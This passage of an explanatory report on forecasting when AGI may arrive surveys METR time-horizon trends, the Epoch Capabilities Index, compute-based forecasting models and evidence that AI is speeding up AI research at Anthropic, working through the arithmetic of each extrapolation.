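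The uneven rise in difficulty with task length may also have affected the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth up to the end of 2024 may have come from models moving through this easier range. Growth since then can't be explained this way, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

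### Measurements since models reached the top of the scale

METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 but acknowledged that it still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026). A month later, it estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails to do so that it can put an upper limit on the model's ability, and that Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks.

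This uncertainty also affects the estimated doubling time. The best model in December 2024, OpenAI's o1, had a horizon of 40 minutes. An increase to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, 14 months later, means the horizon doubled every 3.4 months. The doubling time was 4.8 months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and 2.1 months if it was 66 hours. In May, METR put the 50% horizon of the Mythos preview at about 16 hours and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

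METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

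If the working week is Astra's 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is about 2.5 doublings lower, as GPT-5's was, then Astra can do tasks of about seven hours with 80% reliability. In the spring, LEAP's experts gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but on this measure too the experts seem to have expected much slower progress.

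Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models had been clearly below it a year earlier.

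### From three hours to a working month

A working month, about 167 hours, is a common target for extrapolation. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses it alongside a working day, week and year. From the Mythos preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75

At four months per doubling, this takes 23 months, until spring 2028. At seven months it takes just over 40, until autumn 2029.

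Eighty per cent is a low standard for someone who wants to hand over a month's work and not check it. If *β* stays at the value for GPT-5, each higher standard adds a fixed number of doublings. Going from 80% to 99%, for example, adds

(ln(99) − ln(4)) / 0.56 ≈ 5.7

which is almost as many as going from three hours to a month.

| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doublings needed after May 2026 | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
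|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 80% | 5.75 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 90% | 7.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 95% | 8.5 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 99% | 11.4 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |

The lower rows depend heavily on the shape of the curve, which METR has not measured well at high success rates. But the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, and METR expects horizons at high success rates to do the same.

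Errors in the human times have a modest effect on the forecast. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR treated those times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the dates by about five months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the times recorded for those tasks may be too short, and METR may have underestimated recent growth.

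More importantly, the pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. Growth in computing power may also slow around 2030.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes the opposite case. An agent that can notice and repair all its own mistakes has no limit on the length of task it can do, so at some point each doubling should become easier than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The horizon would then reach a month in late 2027, and by September 2029 it would be infinite:

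4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

METR tested a curve with this general shape on models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better. A forecaster could reasonably use either curve for 2028, because a modest speed-up is hard to detect until several doublings after it begins.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers soon reach top marks on most benchmarks, so no single test covers many years of progress. The ECI combines about 40. Epoch AI gives each model *m* an ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

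score of *m* on *b* ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Because some models have been run on both old and new benchmarks, Epoch AI can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no benchmark in common. The size of a point is arbitrary. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ability of 136 would score about 20%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 164 would score about 80%.

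By Epoch AI's figures, the best model's ECI has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the record GPT-6 Astra had set in September. At the usual pace, the record would have risen two or three points in that time. One release is not enough to establish a new pace, especially since new models tend to raise the record in jumps.

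Ramez Naam, a writer on technology trends, notes that METR's 80% horizon has roughly doubled with each five-point rise in ECI. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the relationship to criticise both measures, but their agreement makes it less likely that the four-month figure results only from METR's choice of tasks. The agreement does not show that the trend extends to all cognitive work, because the ECI, like METR's measure, consists of tests with definite scores.

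### Whether progress has sped up

Progress almost certainly sped up around September 2024, with the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Wiblin reports that the ECI has since risen two to three times as fast as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures but warned that they lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

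The current dispute is about a second speed-up, since late 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos delivered roughly six months of progress in three. Two months later, its successor was back on the old trend. Wiblin thought the jump probably came from Mythos's size, which was rumoured to be five times its predecessor's.

METR found in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, based partly on models the company had not released. Scores on Anthropic's index since October 2025 had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump could explain the public models' scores but argues that it cannot explain those of the internal models. dprkay (2026), in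 *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos plus a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fitted about as well.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training computing power at a faster rate. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind its competitors and was partly catching up.

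These explanations lead to different forecasts. A one-off gain of three months would move the date for month-long tasks at 80% reliability from spring 2028 to the start of that year. If the pace doubled permanently, the remaining 23 months would shrink to less than 12, and models would reach that level in spring 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is much closer to the old pace than to a doubled one. But a trend fitted over several years would be slow to reflect a recent change, and it leaves out unreleased models.

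*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same increase in ability, as each degree does for temperature. A horizon that doubles every four months rises steadily on a logarithmic graph but faster and faster on a graph in hours. A claim that progress is "twice as fast" is therefore always relative to a particular scale. The objection has less force against an extrapolation to a fixed length of task, since a month-long task is the same length on both graphs.

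### Clean tasks and messy ones

Most jobs do not consist of tasks like METR's. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledged: in METR's tasks, a program scores the work, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have lasting consequences. METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

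The reply is that a lower starting point need not mean a slower trend. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the organisation looked at other kinds of work, including operating a computer and driving a car. It found horizons at very different levels but similar exponential growth. Under exponential growth, even a huge gap causes only a fixed delay. If the horizon for messy tasks is a hundredth of the horizon for clean ones, it is behind by

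log₂(100) ≈ 6.6

doublings, or 27 months at the fast pace. Month-long messy tasks would then follow in mid-2030 instead of spring 2028.

The reply fails if the horizon for messy tasks doubles more slowly. Starting from the same hundredfold gap, a horizon that doubled once a year would not reach a month until 2038. Nobody has a good measurement of how fast the horizon for messy tasks doubles, so forecasters with short and long timelines can accept all of METR's measurements and still disagree by eight years. Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is widening. METR's new open-ended tasks may eventually help, but Matt Putz, who worked on them, expects that trends on hard-to-check work will remain difficult to establish.

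Redwood Research's results show how much checkability matters even within software. An agent that can write its own tests can keep trying, see what fails and fix it, so bad decisions do little harm. By March 2026, Redwood Research put the 50% horizon on tasks that agents could check this way, and that needed few new ideas, at between a month and several years, around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. In the group's own trials, agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each of two large programs, though the code was of low quality. They made much less progress on an AI research problem that required them to come up with good ideas and choose between them.

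### The human comparison and the tasks AI never solves

METR times people who have never seen the project before. Wiblin suggests that an employee who knows the software well could do some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. Dividing all the task times by ten would remove 3.3 doublings, which would delay every date in the table by 13 months if the doubling time is four months, or by 23 months if it is seven.

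METR's comparison is fair in that the AI and the humans are equally new to the project, and companies could give an agent more background than METR does. But an employee who spends a year on a project gets better at it. If an agent's notes are a poor substitute for that experience, AI will fall further behind experienced staff as jobs get longer, and a fixed correction for the gap will be too small.

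Repeated attempts also don't help with tasks that a model never solves. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Suppose instead that a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves a third, and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest. Five attempts would then raise its success rate only from 50% to about 66%, and no number of attempts would take it past 67%. Someone would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

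These failures have not lasted, however. GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks around two or three hours long on every attempt, but within nine months METR was running short of tasks hard enough to test the best model. So far, each new generation has mostly left only longer tasks unsolved. Some kinds of work may be too hard for every generation, but METR could easily miss them because it uses only tasks that a program can score.

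### Rising cost

Longer tasks require models to write out more reasoning, and each word takes computing power. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that this would eventually make AI more expensive than the people it replaced, but he has since largely withdrawn the argument. He describes an analysis by Redwood Research, which found that the cost of AI on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer. Models write hundreds or thousands of times as much as they did a few years ago, mainly because people give them bigger jobs, which would also take a person longer.

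At 3% of the human cost, a company could spend about 30 times as much on each task before AI cost as much as a person. LEAP's definition of AGI allows a cost of up to five times the human one, which leaves room for a 170-fold increase. Thinking longer brings smaller and smaller gains, so the extra spending would produce a one-time improvement rather than a faster trend. The 3% figure comes from one analysis of one set of tasks. An agent that has to read thousands of documents, wait for replies and start again could cost much more.

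Written reasoning seems to account for much of the recent progress. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without it, and these doubled only about once a year. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent gain to code interpreters, checking programs and harnesses. It matters little for dating AGI whether the ability comes from the model or from the software around it, but it matters for extrapolation because developers may run out of easy improvements to one before the other.

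### What length of task would count as AGI

Nobody knows of a time horizon that corresponds to AGI. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, made this objection soon after METR published its first results, when many readers took them to mean AGI within five years. A month is a convenient target, but Marcus points out that a software engineer may also oversee projects that last for years. Reaching 2,000 hours (a working year) at 80% reliability would take 3.6 more doublings than a month, which puts it in mid-2029 at the fast pace and late 2031 at the slow one.

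People who prefer a shorter target can reply that employees rarely do a year's work as a single task. They split it into parts, take notes and check results as they go, so an agent that could reliably do a month's work might manage a year's in the same way. But the agent would have to choose sensible parts and notice when the plan had stopped making sense, and models still do worst at these kinds of judgement.

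Redwood Research's estimate is the best evidence against treating any single task length as the threshold. If it is right, models passed a month on one kind of software task by March 2026, and they were plainly not AGI. The table therefore gives dates for a month of well-specified software work. To turn them into dates for AGI, a forecaster has to add the delay for messier work or argue that AI that can do this much software work will speed up AI research enough to eliminate that delay.

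## Models of computing power and automated research

To turn a trend into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to decide how much more progress AGI needs and whether AI's help with research will change the pace. Formal models quantify both. Most of them measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. An algorithm that lets developers train an equally good model on half as many chips doubles effective compute. Sarma and colleagues report that such models now centre on the 2030s, but the most influential early one gave a date around 2050.

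### Estimating AGI's needs from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report usually known as "biological anchors". She wanted to know when a developer could first afford to train AGI, and projected three quantities forward:

affordable effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

AGI becomes possible when this product reaches the amount of computation that AGI requires. Nobody knows that amount, so Cotra took guesses from biology. The human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a thirty-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so growing up takes something like 10^24 operations. Repeating the whole of evolution would take about 10^41. Between these extremes she considered artificial networks about as powerful as a brain, for which

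training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

A network that performs 10^16 operations a second and learns from 10^14 examples needs 10^30 operations for training if each example lasts one second. If the network must run for an hour before it receives feedback on each example, training takes 3,600 times as many operations.

Cotra weighted the guesses by plausibility and got a median of about 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing that computing power would drive the AI boom, but describes her original date as about twenty years too late.

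Algorithms improved much faster than she expected. She assumed the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over a decade, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000.

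Faster growth in effective compute brings the forecast date forward, but it also tests the guesses about how much compute AGI needs. Developers have now trained models with well over 10^26 operations, more than a hundred times the raw figure for a human lifetime, and have not produced a system that is generally agreed to be AGI. This favours Cotra's higher anchors, though it does not refute her lowest, because she had allowed for machines that learn less efficiently than children. Better data on chips or algorithms can't settle the date, because the gap between 10^24 and 10^41 operations would take 17 years to cross at tenfold growth a year.

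### Adding AI's help with research

Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson extended the calculation in 2023 to include AI that speeds up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

In Davidson's model, AI takes over cognitive work gradually. His central guess was that automating all of it would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and that automating the first fifth would take about a ten-thousandth of that. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, going from a fifth to all cognitive work would take four years. But AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work can also do some AI research, which makes effective compute grow faster, so Davidson's central estimate was about three years.

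Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Suppose developers have a fixed stock of chips and AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy ideas have gone, so the next doubling takes more research than the last one did. For each new doubling,

time needed = time the last one took × (increase in research needed / increase in research speed)

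If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four depend on these two increases as follows:

| Increase in research needed | Increase in research speed | Months for each of five doublings | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2 times | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | Accelerates |
| 2 times | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady |
| 2.5 times | 2 times | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3 | Fades |
| 1.6 times | 1.46 times | 12, 13.1, 14.3, 15.7, 17.1 | Fades |

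In the top row, each doubling takes less time than the last. Mathematically, infinitely many would fit into five years, but they would stop when the software approached the best that the chips could support. In the bottom row, ideas get harder to find at the same rate, but the feedback loop fades because researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so doubling the number of AI researchers without increasing the experimental budget does not double progress.

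The 1.46 comes from an equation by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, doubling the labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46. The equation is more favourable to the loop than it may look, because it lets enough extra labour make up for any shortage of chips. If some experiments have to run at full size, compute limits progress however much labour is added.

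Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a decade of data from four AI companies. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is high if researchers' work can easily substitute for chips and near zero if it can't. One version of the analysis gave 2.58, enough for the loop to run on a fixed stock of chips. Another, which accounted for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models, gave −0.10, which is effectively zero and would stop the loop. Historical data therefore leave the most important number in these models largely unsettled.

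### An economy that decides how much to invest

Erdil and his then colleagues at Epoch AI built a broader model, GATE, in 2025. In GATE, investors choose how much to spend on AI, whereas Cotra and Davidson largely used projected spending as an input. The investors buy chips and pay for research, which raises effective compute. AI can then do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which increases output and leaves more to invest. Because the tasks depend on one another, the ones AI can't yet do limit the gains from the ones it can.

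The user still has to enter the effective compute needed to automate everything, so GATE doesn't provide an independent date. It is better for studying what should happen before full automation. Under its standard settings, it would be worth immediately investing trillions of dollars, many times the roughly $600 billion that companies spent in 2026. Either investors don't believe the model's assumptions, or its basic form leaves out too much of what makes them hesitate, such as doubt about whether full automation is possible.

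### From time horizons to research speed-up

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released at the end of 2025, focuses on AI companies. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, followed by AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

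A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company will ever face the choice that defines the Automated Coder milestone. The reader argued that losing every engineer could be a catastrophe, a setback or something the company had already decided to do, and that the milestone could fall anywhere in that range. The modellers accepted the criticism but said every alternative they had considered seemed worse.

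The model is a feedback loop. Human engineers and AI agents supply coding labour, which, along with research compute, determines how many experiments the company can run. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results, determines how useful each one is. The experiments improve the software. Better software and more chips raise effective compute, which improves both the coding agents and their research taste.

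To run the model, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. At first they inferred this from METR's time horizons, which caused most of the problems. In the spring, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one working year, while Lifland thought it would need 125 years. Putting Lifland's figure into Kokotajlo's version moved the date from October 2028 to December 2029.

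Raising the required time horizon from one year to 125 years takes about seven more doublings. If each took the four and a half months Lifland used, they would add more than two and a half years to the forecast. The model added only 14 months because its later doublings were shorter. The forecast therefore depended on guesses about the horizon required and how sharply the trend would bend upwards, and METR's data were not enough to determine either.

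The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a physicist, had made a similar complaint about the group's previous model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). *AI 2027* was the group's widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In one version of the model behind it, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Titotal said that neither past data nor any good argument supported this pattern. The assumed speed-up also meant that an error in the measured time horizon, even by a factor of 60, would hardly change the forecast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a model with a one-hour horizon reaches a working year in 31 months. Starting from one minute instead adds less than seven months, whereas it would add more than two years if every doubling took 4.5 months.

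titotal also found that a curve the group had published did not match the one its code simulated. Lifland acknowledged several mistakes in reply and corrected them. He still defended the upward bend, on the grounds that an AI able to do everything a person can should eventually have no limit on task length, and said his own forecast had never rested on the model alone. The record gives him some support on that last point. The old model put superhuman coders in December 2028, but he had given 2030 because he distrusted it. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

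That month the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1. The simple version takes one line:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. The full model also accounts for the speed-up from the loop, changes in how fast computing power grows and the gradual disappearance of tasks that only people can do.

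Nobody disputes much about what the uplift of an Automated Coder should be, at least compared with a range of one to 125 years. But measuring today's uplift is hard. An internal survey at Anthropic in April averaged 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low because developers who relied on AI were less willing to take part. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. In a separate survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. Value isn't the same thing as coding speed, but the growth rates are worth trying in the formula:

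| Present uplift | Doubling time | Basis | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | Anthropic's staff survey for the level | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | Anthropic's surveys for the growth rate, corrected for one unusually good model | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| 2 | 6.9 months | METR survey, growth over the past year | August 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Kokotajlo's lower bound for the level | Spring 2030 |
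| 2 | 20.5 months | METR survey, growth that respondents expected next | Mid-2033 |

The level matters less than the growth rate. Cutting the excess from 1 to 0.04 delays the date by only two years, while using the respondents' own forecasts delays it by five. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so the last row may reflect that bias more than the likely pace of AI progress, though it may also be right.

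Another method uses revenue. The leading developer's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. The old and new methods all gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. This is a rather weak reason, because the same few people chose the parameters for all the methods, and the AI Futures Project concedes that they may have been unconsciously drawn towards their existing views. Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift formula before he chose his parameters.

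As its other check, the group compared events with *AI 2027*. It found that by August the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which would bring an Automated Coder around the middle of 2027. Naam disagrees, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. Halstead also distrusted the model's output, so he cut his version's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

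### What METR found at Anthropic

In all these models, the loop should first show up as faster progress at the companies with the best AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far. It estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in pace, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues put the part due to AI at 1.7 times the old pace, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8).

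Making a company's research labour 1.7 times as productive would speed up its progress by less than that. In Greenblatt's equation, with research compute fixed, progressing 1.7 times as fast requires 2.6 times the labour. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the same equation, 12 times the labour should have made progress almost four times as fast. Perhaps only some staff have the best model, or experiments limit progress more than the equation assumes, but the most likely explanation is that people overestimate how much a tool has helped them.

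Anthropic's code output suggests a smaller gain. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that research output per person has therefore at least doubled, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if coding contributed a third of a researcher's output in the same kind of equation, eight times the coding would double the total (8^(1/3) = 2). Others at METR reject his conclusion. AI agents can write longer code than necessary, and the gain would be smaller if this accounts for some of the increase.

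The headline figure also depends on the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. An acceleration of 1.4 would still be unusual, but it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a couple of good releases.

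The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR may be right that it wasn't training compute, but a company also uses chips to run experiments, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more of them as AI made its researchers more productive. If research compute grew at the same rate as AI-assisted labour, labour would account for only 55% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, or 44% of the whole. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. AI could fairly be credited with causing the extra spending too, but a forecast still needs to separate labour from chips, because a company can't keep multiplying its experimental chips as quickly as it can copy software.

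METR saw no significant bottlenecks in chips, data or ideas that would prevent further gains over the next 12 months. It also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted that analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving rivals a road map. People still did the research, with help from AI, and METR found only early signs of AI contributing on its own.

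### The dates after METR's report

The finding surprised the modellers. In Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the fastest progress of the three, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Lifland and colleagues responded by discarding the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates: July or September 2027 from the recent trend in research taste, late 2027 from the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, and mid-2028 from the productivity gains that staff report. The group used these results in its overall forecast of 2027 for that milestone.

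These are the most carefully modelled short timelines in print, but their methods are no more independent of one another than the forecasters who relied on METR's report. Most start from data about Anthropic, and all would give later dates if the 1.7 figure were actually 1.2.

The filtering step is also open to doubt. When a model gives 4% to something and a noisy measurement then says it has happened, the measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR had a 50% chance of reporting a speed-up of this size if it was real, and a 5% chance if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is real is then

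(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.05) ≈ 29%

The two reporting rates are invented, and someone who never trusted the model's 4% would get a higher number. But filtering the simulations treats the measurement as certain. If the measurement is right, the model was badly wrong about the present, which is a reason to be careful with the few simulations that happened to fit.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

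When chips are scarce, AI can help research most by improving judgement about how to use them. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill could not affect the comparison. They compared the models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts, and models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

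This is strong evidence that AI can do more than write code that humans have specified. It also directly eases the chip bottleneck, because a laboratory that gets 2.3 times as much from each experiment is in the same position as one with 2.3 times the research compute. By Greenblatt's equation, that would speed up progress by about 45%. But the results of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks can be scored fairly soon, and much of research taste is choosing a question whose value will not be clear for a year.

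Models do much worse when they have to judge proposals without running anything. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for a human judge. With 92 pairs, chance alone can shift a score by about five percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

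Both results can be true of the same systems, because in *TasteVal* a model could try something and revise it based on the outcome, while in *TASTE* it had to judge without testing. This resembles the split between easily checked and hard-to-check work in METR's time horizons. It matters for the loop because some research decisions are too expensive to test. A company about to spend months on its largest training run can't try ten versions first. Halstead had suggested in August that sound judgement and alignment (whether AI reliably does what its developers intend) could become the bottleneck for an Automated Coder even as technical skill kept improving.

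Research taste also has the largest effect on how quickly events follow the Automated Coder. In the spring, Kokotajlo assumed that AI's taste would improve considerably faster than Lifland assumed. The AI Futures Project's model went from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in one year with Kokotajlo's figure and in a year and nine months with Lifland's.

### Erdil's case for later dates

Erdil made the fullest argument for slow progress in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), when he still worked at Epoch AI. He has since moved his forecast earlier, but the argument does not depend on it.

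He starts with why some tasks are easier for AI than others. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception, movement and the pursuit of goals in a changing world, but very little time for mathematics or programming. The abilities people take for granted may therefore need more computation than the ones they find impressive. On this view, rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence that AI is close to matching humans on every task. The large increases in computing power since the early 2010s have brought a handful of broad new abilities, and if several more are missing, each may need another large increase.

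He also doubts that automated research can replace those increases. Better algorithms have tended to appear when researchers had more chips to experiment with, so research labour and computing power may have to grow together. Data could also be a constraint. An AI company can't learn how to manage a factory or negotiate a contract by running more experiments in its own data centre. It needs to collect that experience from AI working in the economy.

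Finally, he argues that if AI were about to do all remote work, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, AI companies should already be earning a noticeable fraction of that. Later evidence has weakened this argument more than his others. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's sales have since flattened, but the industry has still grown faster than a multi-decade forecast would suggest.

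His point about how AI and computing power fit together is harder to dismiss, because the number of chips can't keep growing this fast. AI companies spent about 0.5% of world GDP on capital in 2026. If that doubled every year, it would reach 8% in 2030, more than most governments spend on education. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. They found that electricity and chip production were the tightest constraints. Beyond that, growth in computing power would have to come mostly from better chips and from an economy that grows a few per cent a year.

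Suppose computing power for training grows fourfold a year until 2030 and 1.5-fold a year afterwards. An ability that needs a thousand times more computing power would take five years to reach at the first rate and 17 at the second. If two or three such abilities are missing, and better algorithms don't make up the difference, AGI is decades away.

The slowdown also changes what it would mean to reach 2030 without AGI. Take effective compute this time, and let it grow tenfold a year until the start of 2030 and threefold a year after that. Suppose each further tenfold increase has a 10% chance of being enough for AGI. From the start of 2027, the chance of AGI before 2030 is

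1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

and the median is the middle of 2037. Without the slowdown it would be 2033. Now let 2030 arrive with no AGI. The chance per tenfold increase is the same as before, but each one takes about two years instead of one, and the median moves to late 2043. The forecast has slipped by six years in three, although AI has progressed exactly as planned.

A forecaster who puts a lot of probability on the next three years should therefore be ready to revise the forecast a lot if they pass uneventfully. But the size of that revision depends on how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. In this example, the threefold growth after 2030 might consist of 1.5-fold growth from chips and twofold growth from algorithms. If AI made algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer for Anthropic's progress today, effective compute would grow almost fivefold a year and the revised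 median would be 2039. If AI made them improve three times as fast, effective compute would grow about twelvefold a year, and AI progress would not slow at all despite the slowdown in chips.

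## The theoretical case that something essential is missing

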